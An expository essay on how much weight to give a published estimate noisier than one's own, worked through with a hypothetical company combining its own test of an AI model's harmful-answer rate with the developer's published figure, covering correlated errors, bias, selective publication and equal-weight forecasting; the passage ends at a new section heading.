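# How much weight to give a published estimate that is noisier than your own

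## The two estimates and the weight that combines them best

Organisations often measure something themselves and then find that a better-known body has published a figure for the same thing. A commercial bank forecasts inflation for its own planning and then reads the central bank's forecast. A company tests the AI model inside its product and then reads the developer's published safety evaluation. Each now has two numbers and needs to combine them into one. The recipient is the party with evidence of its own. Its own estimate, x, is what it believed before it saw the publication, and the published figure, y, is the number that everyone can see.

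*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) begins its review of the field with Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true weight. The modern theory dates from 1969, when Bates and Granger worked out how to weight a pair of forecasts so that the error of the combination varies as little as possible. Their method applies to any pair of sources, including when one is a noisier authority, meaning a source that has standing or a wide audience but whose figure carries more error than the recipient's own estimate. Such a figure still deserves some weight, though always less than half, and there is a definite weight above which the combination is less accurate than the recipient's own estimate alone.

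### Accuracy, standing and reach

The everyday word "authority" does not distinguish between accuracy, standing and reach. Accuracy is how close a source's estimates tend to be to the truth. Standing is the deference that a title, a legal mandate or a reputation attracts. Reach is the number of people who see a figure and act on it. The three often occur together, since accurate sources tend to earn reputations that bring audiences, but a source can have a lot of one and little of another.

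An adviser's standing can change how much weight people give to advice even when its accuracy stays the same. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews experiments on advice taking, covers several studies in which researchers gave participants the same advice under different labels. Tost, Gino and Larrick asked people to estimate a person's weight, and participants relied more on an adviser labelled an expert than on one labelled a novice. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found the same with advisers they presented as high or low in a ranking. A person who knows nothing else about an adviser can reasonably treat a label as a clue to accuracy. Once the person knows how large the error in each estimate is, however, the label adds no information, and any extra weight given because of it is a mistake.

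A person's influence on a group is also separate from their accuracy. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, model a group in which each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of their own and other people's beliefs. A person's influence on the group's final opinion depends on who listens to whom, so Pilgrim and Becker treat the correlation between influence and accuracy as a separate variable. When a few members hold most of the influence, the group takes on their errors, whether they are well or badly informed.

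If a single recipient wants only to be as close to the truth as possible, accuracy is the only one of the three properties that belongs in the calculation.

### Noise, bias and an example

An estimate can miss the truth in two ways. Noise is random error, which makes results scatter around a central value when the measurement is repeated on fresh data. Bias is error that goes in the same direction on average, so more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Because of noise, a test that samples 300 user conversations at random will give a slightly different rate of harmful answers each time. If the testers instead draw their prompts from a collection much more hostile than real users are, bias will make the rate too high in every repetition.

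The usual measure of noise is the variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Its square root, the standard error, is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the estimate. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a noisier estimate is less precise.

Suppose a company has built a language model into a product and wants to know how often the model gives harmful answers there. The developer has published a rate of 10%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The company's own test gives 18%, with a standard error of 2 points. The variances are then 16 for the published estimate and 4 for the company's. These numbers are hypothetical, but ordinary sampling could produce them. If the true rate were about 16% and sampling were the only source of error, a standard error of 2 points would correspond to about 336 randomly chosen conversations, and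 one of 4 points to about 84. The developer may well have run far more tests than that in total, but they count here only for how much they reveal about this product, and few of the prompts may resemble what the company's customers type.

In this example, we assume that neither estimate is biased and that their errors are independent, meaning that knowing one would not help predict the other. Shared errors or a bias in either estimate would change the weights. The 8-point gap between the estimates is somewhat wide under these assumptions but doesn't contradict them. The difference between two such estimates has a variance of 20 and therefore a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the errors are normally distributed, a gap of 8 points or more would occur about 7% of the time.

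### The best weight

The company forms its final estimate by giving the published figure a share w and its own estimate the rest:

final estimate = w·y + (1 − w)·x

With a weight of 0, the final estimate ignores the developer's figure. With a weight of 1, it equals that figure, and with a weight of 0.5, it is the midpoint of the two estimates. The best weight minimizes expected squared error, which is the squared distance between the final estimate and the truth, averaged over all the values the two errors could have taken. Squaring makes large misses count for much more than small ones.

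Write Vx for the variance of the own estimate and Vy for the variance of the published figure. The error of the final estimate is w times the published figure's error plus (1 − w) times the own error. Squaring that sum gives a term for each error and a cross term that multiplies them together. Because the errors are independent and average zero, the cross term averages zero as well, which leaves

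expected squared error = w²·Vy + (1 − w)²·Vx

Raising w brings in more of the developer's noise and removes some of the company's own. The minimum lies where a small further step makes no difference, that is, where the slope 2w·Vy − 2(1 − w)·Vx equals zero. Solving for w gives the best weight:

w* = Vx / (Vx + Vy)

For the company this weight is 4/20, or 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 18% = 16.4%, and its variance is 0.04 × 16 + 0.64 × 4 = 3.2, compared with 4 for the company's own estimate. The company gains this accuracy by moving its estimate only 1.6 of the 8 points towards the published figure, which has four times the variance of its own.

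Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting, because each source receives weight in proportion to its precision. The company's precision is 1/4 and the developer's is 1/16, so the developer supplies one fifth of the total. Precisions add, so the combined estimate has a precision of 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/3.2. The company's estimate is equivalent to 336 test conversations, and the developer's adds another 84. Ignoring the developer's estimate would discard those 84 valid conversations, while weighting the two estimates equally would count them as if they were 336.

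Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same weight differently. They assume that both estimates come from normal distributions centred on the truth, and find that the value of the truth that makes the observed pair most likely is the same weighted mean. The rule does not depend on normality, because the derivation from squared error requires only finite variances. Wang and colleagues extend the rule to more than two forecasts, and to forecasts with correlated errors, by replacing the two variances with the full matrix of variances and covariances.

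The best weight, w*, depends only on the two variances, not on how far apart the estimates are or whether the published figure is good news. The formula also never gives exactly zero. Pilgrim and Becker conclude that even an expert surrounded by much less accurate people should put some weight on their opinions. In practice, though, the weight can be too small to matter. If the developer's standard error were 20 points, its variance would be 400, the best weight would be about 1%, and using the developer's estimate would reduce the company's expected squared error by only about 1%.

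### What a wrong weight costs

Few recipients will hit the best weight exactly, so the penalty for missing it matters as much as the weight itself. Multiplying out the expression for expected squared error and completing the square gives

expected squared error = Vx·Vy / (Vx + Vy) + (w − w*)² · (Vx + Vy)

The first part is the minimum, 3.2 in the example. The second part, the penalty, is the squared distance from the best weight times the sum of the variances. For independent errors, that sum is also the variance of the gap y − x, here 20. The recipient's choice of weight therefore matters little if the two sources seldom differ by much, and a wrong weight adds more error the more widely they tend to differ.

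| Weight on the published figure | Final estimate | Expected squared error | Compared with ignoring the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 4.0 | the same |
| 0.1 | 17.2% | 3.4 | better |
| 0.2 | 16.4% | 3.2 | best possible |
| 0.3 | 15.6% | 3.4 | better |
| 0.4 | 14.8% | 4.0 | the same |
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 5.0 | worse |
| 1 | 10.0% | 16.0 | four times as bad |

The curve is a parabola, symmetric about the best weight. Ignoring the developer means a weight of 0, which is 0.2 below the best weight, so it carries the same penalty as a weight of 0.4, which is 0.2 above it. By symmetry, the break-even weight is always twice the best weight, or 2w*. The published figure improves the recipient's accuracy on average at any weight between 0 and 2w*. In this example, over-reliance, or giving the figure more than its best weight, starts at 0.2 but only loses part of the possible gain until the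 weight passes 0.4. Beyond that, the recipient would be more accurate on average without the figure.

Pilgrim and Becker arrive at an equivalent condition by asking when an expert gains from listening to a group. If w is the weight on the other party's estimate, the expert gains when the expert's own variance exceeds w/(2 − w) times the other party's variance. At a weight of 0.4 the fraction is 0.4/1.6, or one quarter, and a quarter of 16 is 4, which equals the company's own variance, so the company breaks even. They also point out that when the other party is more accurate, the break-even weight is greater than 1, so every weight between 0 and 1 helps, and so does adopting the other party's estimate outright. If both estimates are unbiased and independent, too much deference can leave the recipient worse off than no deference only when the published figure is noisier than the recipient's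 own estimate.

These results are averages over many occasions, and on any single occasion the published figure may move the recipient further from the truth. If errors are normally distributed, a company that uses the best weight of 0.2 gets closer to the truth than its own estimate about 58% of the time. This falls to exactly half at the break-even weight of 0.4, and to 46% at a weight of 0.5. A recipient who remembers only a few cases could easily draw the wrong lesson from them.

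The company can also lose more than it can gain by using the developer's figure. Combining the figure with its own estimate lowers the variance by at most 0.8, from 4 to 3.2, which shrinks the standard error from 2 points to about 1.8. Adopting the figure outright raises the variance by 12, to 16. The possible gain shrinks and the possible loss grows as the published figure gets noisier.

Near the bottom, however, the curve is flat. Using a weight of 0.3 when the best weight is 0.2 raises the expected squared error by only about 6%. The same flatness makes it hard for forecasters to show that one set of weights beats another. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights must be "surprisingly disparate" before the difference between the resulting forecasts means much, because the variability of the underlying forecasts easily swamps it. A company needs to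 know that the best weight for the developer's estimate is far below 0.5, but it doesn't need to settle whether that weight is 0.15 or 0.25.

There is some evidence that accurate people tend to keep the weight they give to others' estimates below break-even. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six published datasets, with 2,236 trials in which a group worked on an estimate, and found that even the most accurate quarter of participants were more likely to improve than to get worse after exchanging views with others. This finding applies only loosely to a noisier authority, because the participants were hearing from a group. Errors within a group partly cancel, so the group will often have been more accurate than they were. Pilgrim and Becker also caution that dividing participants into quarters is too coarse to isolate people with real expertise.

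### Splitting the difference

Taking the simple average of 18% and 10%, which is 14%, gives the company a less accurate estimate than its own test alone. The average has a variance of (4 + 16)/4 = 5, while the test has a variance of 4. Many people would still settle on 14%, because it looks fair and requires no arithmetic about variances.

Whether averaging helps depends only on the ratio of the two variances. The average has a variance of (Vx + Vy)/4, which is smaller than Vx only if Vy is less than three times Vx. This means the published estimate's standard error must be less than √3 (about 1.7) times your own. A company with a standard error of 2 points gains from averaging with any unbiased and independent source whose standard error is below about 3.5 points, so the developer's 4 points is slightly too high. The break-even rule gives the same limit, since a weight of one half is safe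 only when the best weight is above one quarter.

| Published variance ÷ own variance | Best weight | Break-even weight | Variance left at the best weight (own = 1) | Variance left after averaging (own = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.50 |

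An equal split is best only when the two sources are equally reliable, as *Context of advice* also notes, although it still beats ignoring the published estimate up to a variance ratio of three. Clemen and Winkler (1986) explain that giving every forecast the same weight means treating the forecasts as exchangeable, as if it made no difference which forecast came from which source. A recipient who knows that its own test is more precise has information that contradicts this assumption.

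Simple averages have an excellent record in forecasting. Wang and colleagues report that equal weights have proved hard to beat for decades. In the M4 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods, a plain equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle, because the weights that are best in theory often fail to beat equal weights. Much of the explanation is that forecasters don't know the best weights and have to estimate them from past errors. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this estimation adds noise, which can outweigh the benefit of unequal weights.

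That explanation applies less to a recipient with one published figure. A forecaster who combines twenty models has to estimate many weights, but the recipient needs only the ratio of two variances. Bednarik and Schultze make this point about advice from a single person. The evidence for simple averages also comes largely from pools of broadly comparable forecasts. Wang and colleagues cite Timmermann's earlier finding that the success of averaging depends strongly on how much the forecasts differ in error variance. When the published estimate has four times the variance of the recipient's own, the average is less accurate than the recipient's estimate alone, even though averaging requires no estimated weights.

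### How far a recipient can misjudge the ratio

A company will usually have a fair idea of its own standard error but only a rough idea of the developer's. Bednarik and Schultze studied how much misjudging accuracy matters. Their setting is the judge-advisor system, the standard laboratory setup for research on advice, in which one person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate of the same quantity, and then gives a final answer. Soll and Larrick had modelled this situation in 2009, but they compared only averaging the two estimates with choosing one and discarding the other. Bednarik and Schultze added weighting the estimates by their perceived accuracy, and allowed that perception to be wrong.

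They write m for the true ratio of the adviser's variance to the person's own, which is 4 for the company, and p for the factor by which the person misjudges it. Someone who believes the ratio to be p·m gives the advice a weight of 1/(1 + p·m). When p is 1 this is the best weight. When p is above 1 the person thinks too well of their own estimate, and when p is below 1 they think too well of the adviser. The variance of the final estimate, as a fraction of the person's original variance, is then

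r = m(1 + p²m) / (1 + pm)²

The advice has helped whenever r is below 1, which requires the perceived ratio p·m to be greater than (m − 1)/2. The company must believe that the developer's variance is at least 1.5 times its own; the true ratio is 4. In standard errors, the company can underestimate the developer's 4 points as about 2.4 and still benefit from the advice. More generally, a recipient who assumes that the authority's relative variance is at least half its true value never loses by listening. This wide margin is the main reason to prefer rough weighting to no weighting.

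However, overestimating the ratio is safer than underestimating it. Suppose the company misjudges the ratio by a factor of three. If it takes the ratio to be 12, it gives the developer a weight of about 0.08 and ends with a variance of 3.5, still better than the 4 it would get by ignoring the developer. If it takes the ratio to be 4/3, it gives the developer a weight of about 0.43 and ends with a variance of 4.2, which is worse than ignoring the developer. A recipient that is overconfident in its own estimate never does worse than if it had ignored the published figure, because overconfidence only moves the result back towards its own estimate. A recipient that can't tell how noisy a published figure is therefore risks less by assuming more noise.

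Bednarik and Schultze find that imperfect weighting beats simple averaging once the two parties differ at least moderately in accuracy. The company need only recognise that its own test is the better one, because weighting by any perceived ratio above 1 beats an equal split. Averaging is still better when the difference is small and hard to detect. If the developer's variance were only 1.5 times the company's, weighting would beat averaging only for perceived ratios between 1 and about 2.3, and a company that was quite unsure of the ratio might sensibly weight the two estimates equally.

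Choosing does worse, beating weighting only when the recipient correctly identifies the more accurate source but badly underestimates the difference. For the company, that means a perceived ratio between 1 and 1.5. A recipient could also average when the perceived ratio is below 3 and keep its own estimate when it is higher. Bednarik and Schultze tested this rule too and found that weighting does better over a wide range. Under the rule, a company that knows the ratio is 4 would keep its own estimate and forgo the gain of 0.8. If it mistakenly believed the ratio was 2, it would average and end with a variance of 5, whereas weighting based on the same belief would give about 3.6.

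The analysis is theoretical and assumes unbiased, independent errors. It calculates how much misjudgement a recipient can tolerate but does not measure how much recipients actually misjudge. It also treats the misjudgement as fixed, while a real company may weight the developer heavily in one quarter and hardly at all in the next. Claeskens and colleagues show that when the weight varies at random, independently of the two estimates, the expected squared error rises by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap. If the company's weight averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the increase is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, which cancels the entire gain from combining the estimates.

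Claeskens and colleagues show that when the weight depends on the figures themselves, the combined estimate is biased even though both figures are unbiased, and that the bias equals the covariance between the weight and the gap. For example, a company under commercial pressure might give the developer's figure a weight of 0.4 whenever it is lower than its own and ignore it whenever it is higher. The weight would average 0.2, but with normally distributed errors, the company's final estimates of the rate of harmful answers would be about 0.7 points too low on average. Its expected squared error would be 4, the same as if it had never read the developer's report.

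## Errors that are shared, biased or of unknown size

The company in the example got a weight of 0.2 by assuming that the two errors are independent, that neither estimate is biased, and that it knows how large both errors are. Few real recipients can assume all of this. Dropping the assumptions one at a time usually lowers the best weight, sometimes to zero or below.

### Shared errors

Two estimates share an error when the same cause pushes both away from the true value. For example, a commercial bank and a central bank may base their inflation forecasts on the same early wage data. If those data are too low, both forecasts will probably be too low. The correlation of the errors, ρ, measures how closely they move together. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move in exact proportion.

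Write s_x and s_y for the standard errors of the own estimate and the published figure. The cross term that averaged zero for independent errors now averages 2w(1 − w)·ρ·s_x·s_y. Minimizing the expected squared error with this term included gives

w* = (s_x² − ρ·s_x·s_y) / (s_x² + s_y² − 2ρ·s_x·s_y)

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, credit this formula to Bates and Granger. Particle physicists also use it to combine results from different experiments. For the company, the formula becomes (4 − 8ρ)/(20 − 16ρ).

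| Correlation ρ | Best weight | Final estimate | Expected squared error at the best weight | Expected squared error at a weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 16.4% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 17.0% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 18.0% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 19.5% | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 22.6% | 2.2 | 5.5 |

A company that wrongly assumes independence keeps the published estimate's weight at 0.2. The break-even weight is still twice the best weight, so a weight of 0.2 stops helping once the correlation exceeds about 0.31 and the best weight falls below 0.1.

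Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, picture each error, as long as ρ is below s_x/s_y, as the sum of a common part, with variance ρ·s_x·s_y, and a separate part. At a correlation of 0.25, the common part has a variance of 2, which leaves separate variances of 2 for the company and 14 for the developer. No choice of weight can reduce the common part, so the company can set it aside and apply the inverse-variance rule to the rest, which gives the developer's estimate a weight of 2/(2 + 14) = 0.125. At a correlation of 0.5, the common part is the company's entire error, so averaging cannot reduce it.

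The best weight for the published figure always reaches zero at ρ = s_x/s_y, so the noisier the figure, the less correlation it takes to make it useless in an average. If the developer's standard error were 8 points instead of 4, a correlation of 0.25 would be enough. A company that has no idea what the correlation is can be sure of not losing accuracy only if it gives the figure no weight.

### Negative weights

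At a correlation of 0.7, the best weight on the developer's figure is about −0.18. The company should then move its estimate away from that figure, from 18% to about 19.5%, which is outside the range of the two estimates.

A negative weight can make sense. Suppose both teams use the same program to grade answers, and the program misses one kind of harmful answer that is especially common among the developer's prompts. The flaw lowers both rates, but the developer's more. If the developer's rate is well below the company's, that is a sign that the program has missed a lot and that the company's rate is also too low. Valassi and Chierici explain that a noisier measurement with a negative weight helps by exposing an error that affects both measurements but affects the noisier one more. In their example, one measurement gives 99 with a standard error of 4 and another gives 101 with a standard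 error of 8. With a correlation of 0.875, the best combination is 1.5 × 99 − 0.5 × 101 = 98, which is below both measurements and has a standard error of only 3.2.

Few people would trust such a result, because it depends heavily on knowing the correlation. If the company believed that ρ was 0.9, it would use a weight of −0.57 and expect a squared error of 2.2. If ρ were really 0.5, that weight would give an expected squared error of 7.9, about twice what the company would get by ignoring the developer. Assuming perfect correlation would not be a safe default, because it would give a weight of −1, a final estimate of 26% and a calculated error of zero. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, also warns that assuming full correlation is not always conservative.

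Past data rarely show the correlation precisely enough to determine the best weight. Suppose the company has 20 past cases in which the truth later became known, and the two estimates' errors in those cases have a correlation of 0.7. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.37 to 0.87. The best weight on the published estimate could then be anywhere from about 0.07 to −0.49, even if the company knew both standard errors exactly.

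Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) shows that forbidding negative weights has the same effect as shrinking the estimated covariances. Radchenko and colleagues show that the practice raises the weights on average but also makes them less erratic, and that the benefit of steadier weights can outweigh the upward bias. They also find that zero is seldom the best cut-off. With the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, allowing slightly negative weights could improve the combined forecast by more than 10% compared with stopping at zero. But they had many forecasters and a long record on which to tune the cut-off. For a company with one published figure, stopping at zero is sensible. If the true correlation is 0.7, this leaves the expected squared error at 4 when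 a negative weight could reduce it to 3.7, but it protects the company from much larger losses if it has misjudged the correlation.

### Counting the same figure twice

What a recipient regards as its own estimate may already include the published figure. Suppose the company combines 18% and 10% into 16.4%, as before, and records only the result. Next quarter, an analyst who doesn't know where the 16.4% came from treats it as the company's own evidence, with a variance of 3.2, and combines it with the developer's 10% again. The inverse-variance rule gives the developer's figure a weight of one sixth, and the estimate falls to 15.3%.

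The developer's figure now has a total share of one third, above the best weight of 20%. The analyst will believe the variance has fallen to 2.7, but it has risen to about 3.6. If someone repeats the exercise once more, the share reaches 43%, past the break-even weight of 40%. The company's estimate would then be less accurate than if it had never seen the developer's report, even though each analyst applied the standard rule correctly to the numbers at hand.

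Using the correlation formula would have prevented this error. The 16.4% already includes the developer's figure with a weight of one fifth, so its covariance with that figure is 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, which is also the variance of the 16.4% estimate. This makes the formula's numerator, and therefore the weight, zero. If the company had originally split the difference and recorded 14%, the formula would give a weight of −0.6, which brings the estimate back to 16.4%. The company could trust this negative weight because it knows exactly how much of the published figure it used the first time. It is simpler, though, to keep the original 18% on file and start again from there.

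The noisier estimate can also be copied from the more precise one. Radchenko and colleagues point out that if one forecast is just another forecast with unrelated noise added, the best weight for the noisier one is zero. This would be the case if the developer had taken the company's 18% and added noise with a variance of 12. The developer's figure would have a variance of 16, as in the example, but it would contain no new information about the true rate. A central bank that builds its forecast on a survey of commercial banks is a partial example.

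Repetition by third parties adds no information either, though participants in experiments often miss this. Valassi and Chierici replace one of their measurements with two almost identical ones, correlated at 99.999%. The two split the original's weight between them, and the second adds essentially no information to the first. If the developer's 10% appears in its own report, a trade magazine and a consultant's briefing, the company still has one figure from the developer.

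### Bias

Suppose the company has learned from earlier releases that the developer's tests understate the rate by 5 points, perhaps because the developer's prompts are milder than what customers type. The company should first correct this bias by adding 5 points to the developer's figure, which makes it 15%. The figure's variance is still 16, and its best weight is still 0.2. The combined estimate is 17.4%, with an expected squared error of 3.2.

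If the company leaves the bias in, a weight of 0.2 carries one fifth of it, or 1 point, into the final estimate. This adds 1 squared, or 1, to the expected squared error, raising it to 4.2. The company would do better to ignore the developer, which gives an error of 4. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) accounts for both bias and noise by replacing each source's variance with its mean squared error, which is its variance plus its squared bias. For the developer this is 16 + 25 = 41, so the best weight for the uncorrected figure is 4/45, or about 0.09, which gives an expected squared error of 3.6. This is better than ignoring the developer, but the improvement is less than half of what the company would get by removing the bias.

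In this example, removing the bias at a weight of 0.2 is worth 1.0, while combining the estimates was worth only 0.8. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports a similar result for Bates and Granger's original data. The errors of a combined forecast often follow a pattern over time, so past errors help predict the next one, and correcting for this can improve accuracy more than combining did.

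When both estimates are biased in the same direction, the effect on the best weight is like that of correlated errors. If the company's own test also understated the rate by just 1 point, the best weight on the developer's uncorrected figure would be exactly zero. Radchenko and colleagues show that shared biases can make the best weight negative even when the random errors are unrelated.

A recipient often suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction. The company may know only that the developer's prompts differ from its customers', and judge that the resulting bias is as likely to be positive as negative, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The company then has no correction to subtract, but the uncertainty adds 9 to the developer's variance, so the best weight on the developer's estimate falls to 4/(4 + 16 + 9), or about 0.14.

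A larger test would not remove this uncertainty. If the developer ran four times as many prompts of the same kind, the noise variance would fall from 16 to 4, but the 9 from the possible bias would remain. The best weight would be 4/17, or 0.24, instead of the 0.5 it would be without the possible bias. An uncorrected understatement of 5 points sets an even stricter limit. Measured by squared error, a figure with that bias is never more accurate than an estimate from about 54 randomly chosen conversations with the company's own customers, however many prompts the developer runs.

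### When only some results are published

A developer can mislead recipients by choosing which results to release, even if every figure comes from an honest test. But if the company knows that the developer has run one test and releases only results below 20%, the best weight for a published figure of 10% is still 0.2. The company can already see that 10% is below 20%, so it learns nothing more from the fact that the figure was published.

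If nothing appears, however, the company can infer that the result was 20% or higher. If the errors are normally distributed and the company has no other evidence about the rate, it should then raise its estimate from 18% to about 19%. If it lowers its estimate when good results come out but leaves it unchanged when nothing does, its estimates will be too low by about 0.3 points on average.

The company should read less into the developer's silence if the developer may not have run the test. If the company thinks there is only an even chance that the test was run, it should raise its estimate by about a quarter of a point in response to silence, instead of a full point.

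The problem is worse when the developer runs several tests and publishes the most flattering one. If the results are independent and each has a standard error of 4 points, the lowest of two is on average about 2.3 points below the truth, the lowest of four about 4.1, and the lowest of ten about 6.2. A company that knows how many tests were run can correct for this as it would for any other known bias. Otherwise, it has to add its best guess of the understatement to the published figure and also give the figure less weight, because the size of the understatement is uncertain.

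### How people treat biased experts

In one early set of experiments, people both shifted a biased source's figure and gave it less weight. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked 121 undergraduates to value hypothetical used cars. The students saw a standard list price, estimates from people who had inspected the car, or both. Each inspector was an ordinary driver, someone with a little training in car repair, or an expert mechanic, and was either a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or independent.

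Birnbaum and Stegner tested when people correct for bias. If people combine all the figures and then adjust the total, an inspector's expertise should not affect the size of the adjustment. If they average in the bias as a separate piece of information, the adjustment should be smaller for experts. If they correct the inspector's figure before averaging, the adjustment should be larger for experts, because experts' figures get more weight. The results supported correction before averaging. Students who were asked for a fair price treated a $500 estimate as about $502 when it came from an independent inspector, $459 when it came from a friend of the seller and $538 when it came from a friend of the buyer.

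The weight the students gave an estimate depended mostly on the inspector's expertise, but bias reduced it for the most expert inspectors. In the fair-price group, an independent expert's estimate had 4.3 times the weight of the list price, while estimates from experts who were friends of either party had between 2.6 and 2.8 times. If we read these weights as precisions, the students treated a biased expert as having about 60% more error variance than an independent one. The company made a similar adjustment when it raised the developer's variance from 16 to 25 for a bias of unknown sign. The cars were imaginary and had no true price, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the students adjusted by the right amount.

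A fifth experiment, with 60 students, found a less defensible habit. Students gave extra weight to the lower estimate when judging for the buyer and to the higher one when judging for the seller. In the buyer's role, 58 of the 60 did this. The habit biases the final estimate, as it did for the company under commercial pressure.

### Estimating the size of the errors

Many authorities publish a figure without a standard error, or with one that covers only sampling error. A recipient can still estimate the variance of the published figure, without knowing the true rate, if it has several pairs of figures to compare. The company, for example, might have one pair for each release of the model. The true rate cancels out of each gap y − x, so if the errors are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances. If the company finds a gap variance of 20 and knows that its own variance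 is 4, it can attribute the other 16 to the developer's figure.

The method needs more than a handful of pairs. With ten pairs and normally distributed errors, the estimate of 16 has a standard error of about 9, so the company might easily get anything from 7 to 25. The corresponding weights run from about 0.38 to 0.14, all below the break-even weight of 0.4, so even this rough estimate would probably leave the company better off than ignoring the developer. The company can learn very little from a single gap. The 8-point gap in the example, taken at face value, would imply a published variance of 60.

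Shared errors make the method give the developer's estimate too much weight. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the two estimates has a variance of only 12, because both tend to miss on the same side. The company would subtract its own variance of 4, conclude that the developer's is 8, and give the developer's estimate a weight of one third. The correct weight is zero, and using one third would raise the company's expected squared error from 4 to 5.3. The more the two parties rely on the same data or methods, the more closely their estimates will agree, and the more accurate the published estimate will seem.

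The method also depends on the company knowing its own variance. Companies often estimate this by repeating their test, but a repeat with the same prompts and graders has the same flaws, so it misses systematic error. Suppose these flaws affect each release differently and raise the company's variance from 4 to 13, so that the gaps have a variance of 29. The company will subtract 4, attribute the remaining 25 to the developer, and give the developer's figure a weight of 4/29, or 0.14. The right weight is 13/29, or 0.45. If the flaws affected every release equally, they would produce a nonzero average gap instead, but that average would not show which party was biased.

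A third source with independent errors can resolve this. Three sources form three pairs, and the variances of the gaps within those pairs are enough to work out the three unknown error variances. To get its own error variance, the company adds the variances of its gaps with the other two sources, subtracts the variance of the gap between those two, and halves the result. It is hard, though, to find a third source whose errors are independent of both the others.

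The usual formula for the standard error of a rate depends on the rate itself, so a test that happens to come out low also looks more precise than it is. Lista shows this with counts. If two equally good measurements give 10 and 20, the sensible combination is 15, but weighting each by its apparent precision gives 13.3. If the company calculated the standard errors from the observed rates, 10% in 84 conversations and 18% in 336, the developer's weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.29 simply because its result was low. Lista's remedy is to recalculate both errors at the combined value and then combine again. Doing this once brings the developer's weight back to 0.2.

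### Why equal weights often win, and when they don't

When error sizes are hard to estimate, it might seem safer to simply average the two figures, and the forecast combination puzzle appears to support this.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) collects other reasons, besides noise in the estimated weights, why a simple average of forecasts can beat one with fitted weights. One is that the relationships behind the forecasts change over time, so weights fitted to the past no longer suit the future. Another is that many forecasts are so weak that the best weights are close to equal. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) notes that Smith and Wallis's 2009 account, the best known of those based on estimation error, shows that a simple average can beat estimated weights if the best weights are close to equal. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear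 Pool* (2024) regards equal performance as a plausible default when nobody knows which forecast is better.

The company does know that the developer's estimate is noisier than its own, so a fixed weight of 0.5 on that estimate is certainly too high. An estimated weight will be roughly right. Suppose the company estimates both variances from only ten past cases in which the truth became known. Its weight will then vary around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, which adds about 0.2 to its expected squared error. A weight of 0.5 adds 1.8. If the developer's variance were 5 instead of 16, the fixed weight would be the better choice. The best weight would be 0.44, so using 0.5 would add only about 0.03, while estimating the weight from ten cases would again add about 0.2.

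Claeskens and colleagues found the same contrast in a million simulations, each of which estimated the weights from 30 past observations. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, estimated weights that took account of the correlation had an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights. When one forecast was much better, estimated weights reduced the error variance by up to about 15%. At that extreme, the noisier forecast had about 2.3 times the error variance of the better one. Equal weights gave an error variance of 2.71, while the better forecast alone would have given about 2.32, so averaging was worse than ignoring the noisier forecast.

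In their simulations, Claeskens and colleagues also tried a simpler estimated weight that ignores the correlation and uses only the two variances. It did almost as well as equal weights when the forecasts were similar and captured nearly all of the gain when they were not. Smith and Wallis had recommended this approach because estimating a correlation adds so much noise. The advice suits a recipient that has no reason to expect shared errors. A company that knows both parties used the same data should still use its judgement to lower the weight, since ignoring a correlation of 0.5 would turn a gain into a loss.

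*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* shows that different weights are hard to tell apart by their results, so a test that finds no significant difference between them is weak evidence for equal weights.

The ratio of the variances may also change, for instance when a developer improves its tests. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) cites Timmermann's view that changing conditions make weights unstable but are also a reason to combine forecasts. A recipient whose own estimate is much better can tolerate some error in the ratio. If the developer halved its variance to 8 and the company failed to notice, the company's old weight of 0.2 would give an expected squared error of 2.9, slightly better than the 3.0 from an equal split.

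## Whether to weigh an authority's view or adopt it

So far the published figure has been one more piece of evidence to combine with the rest. Some philosophers think that a person who has found a better-placed authority should adopt its view instead of weighing it against their own. The weight on the authority's figure in the formula would then always be 1.

### Replacing reasons or adding to them

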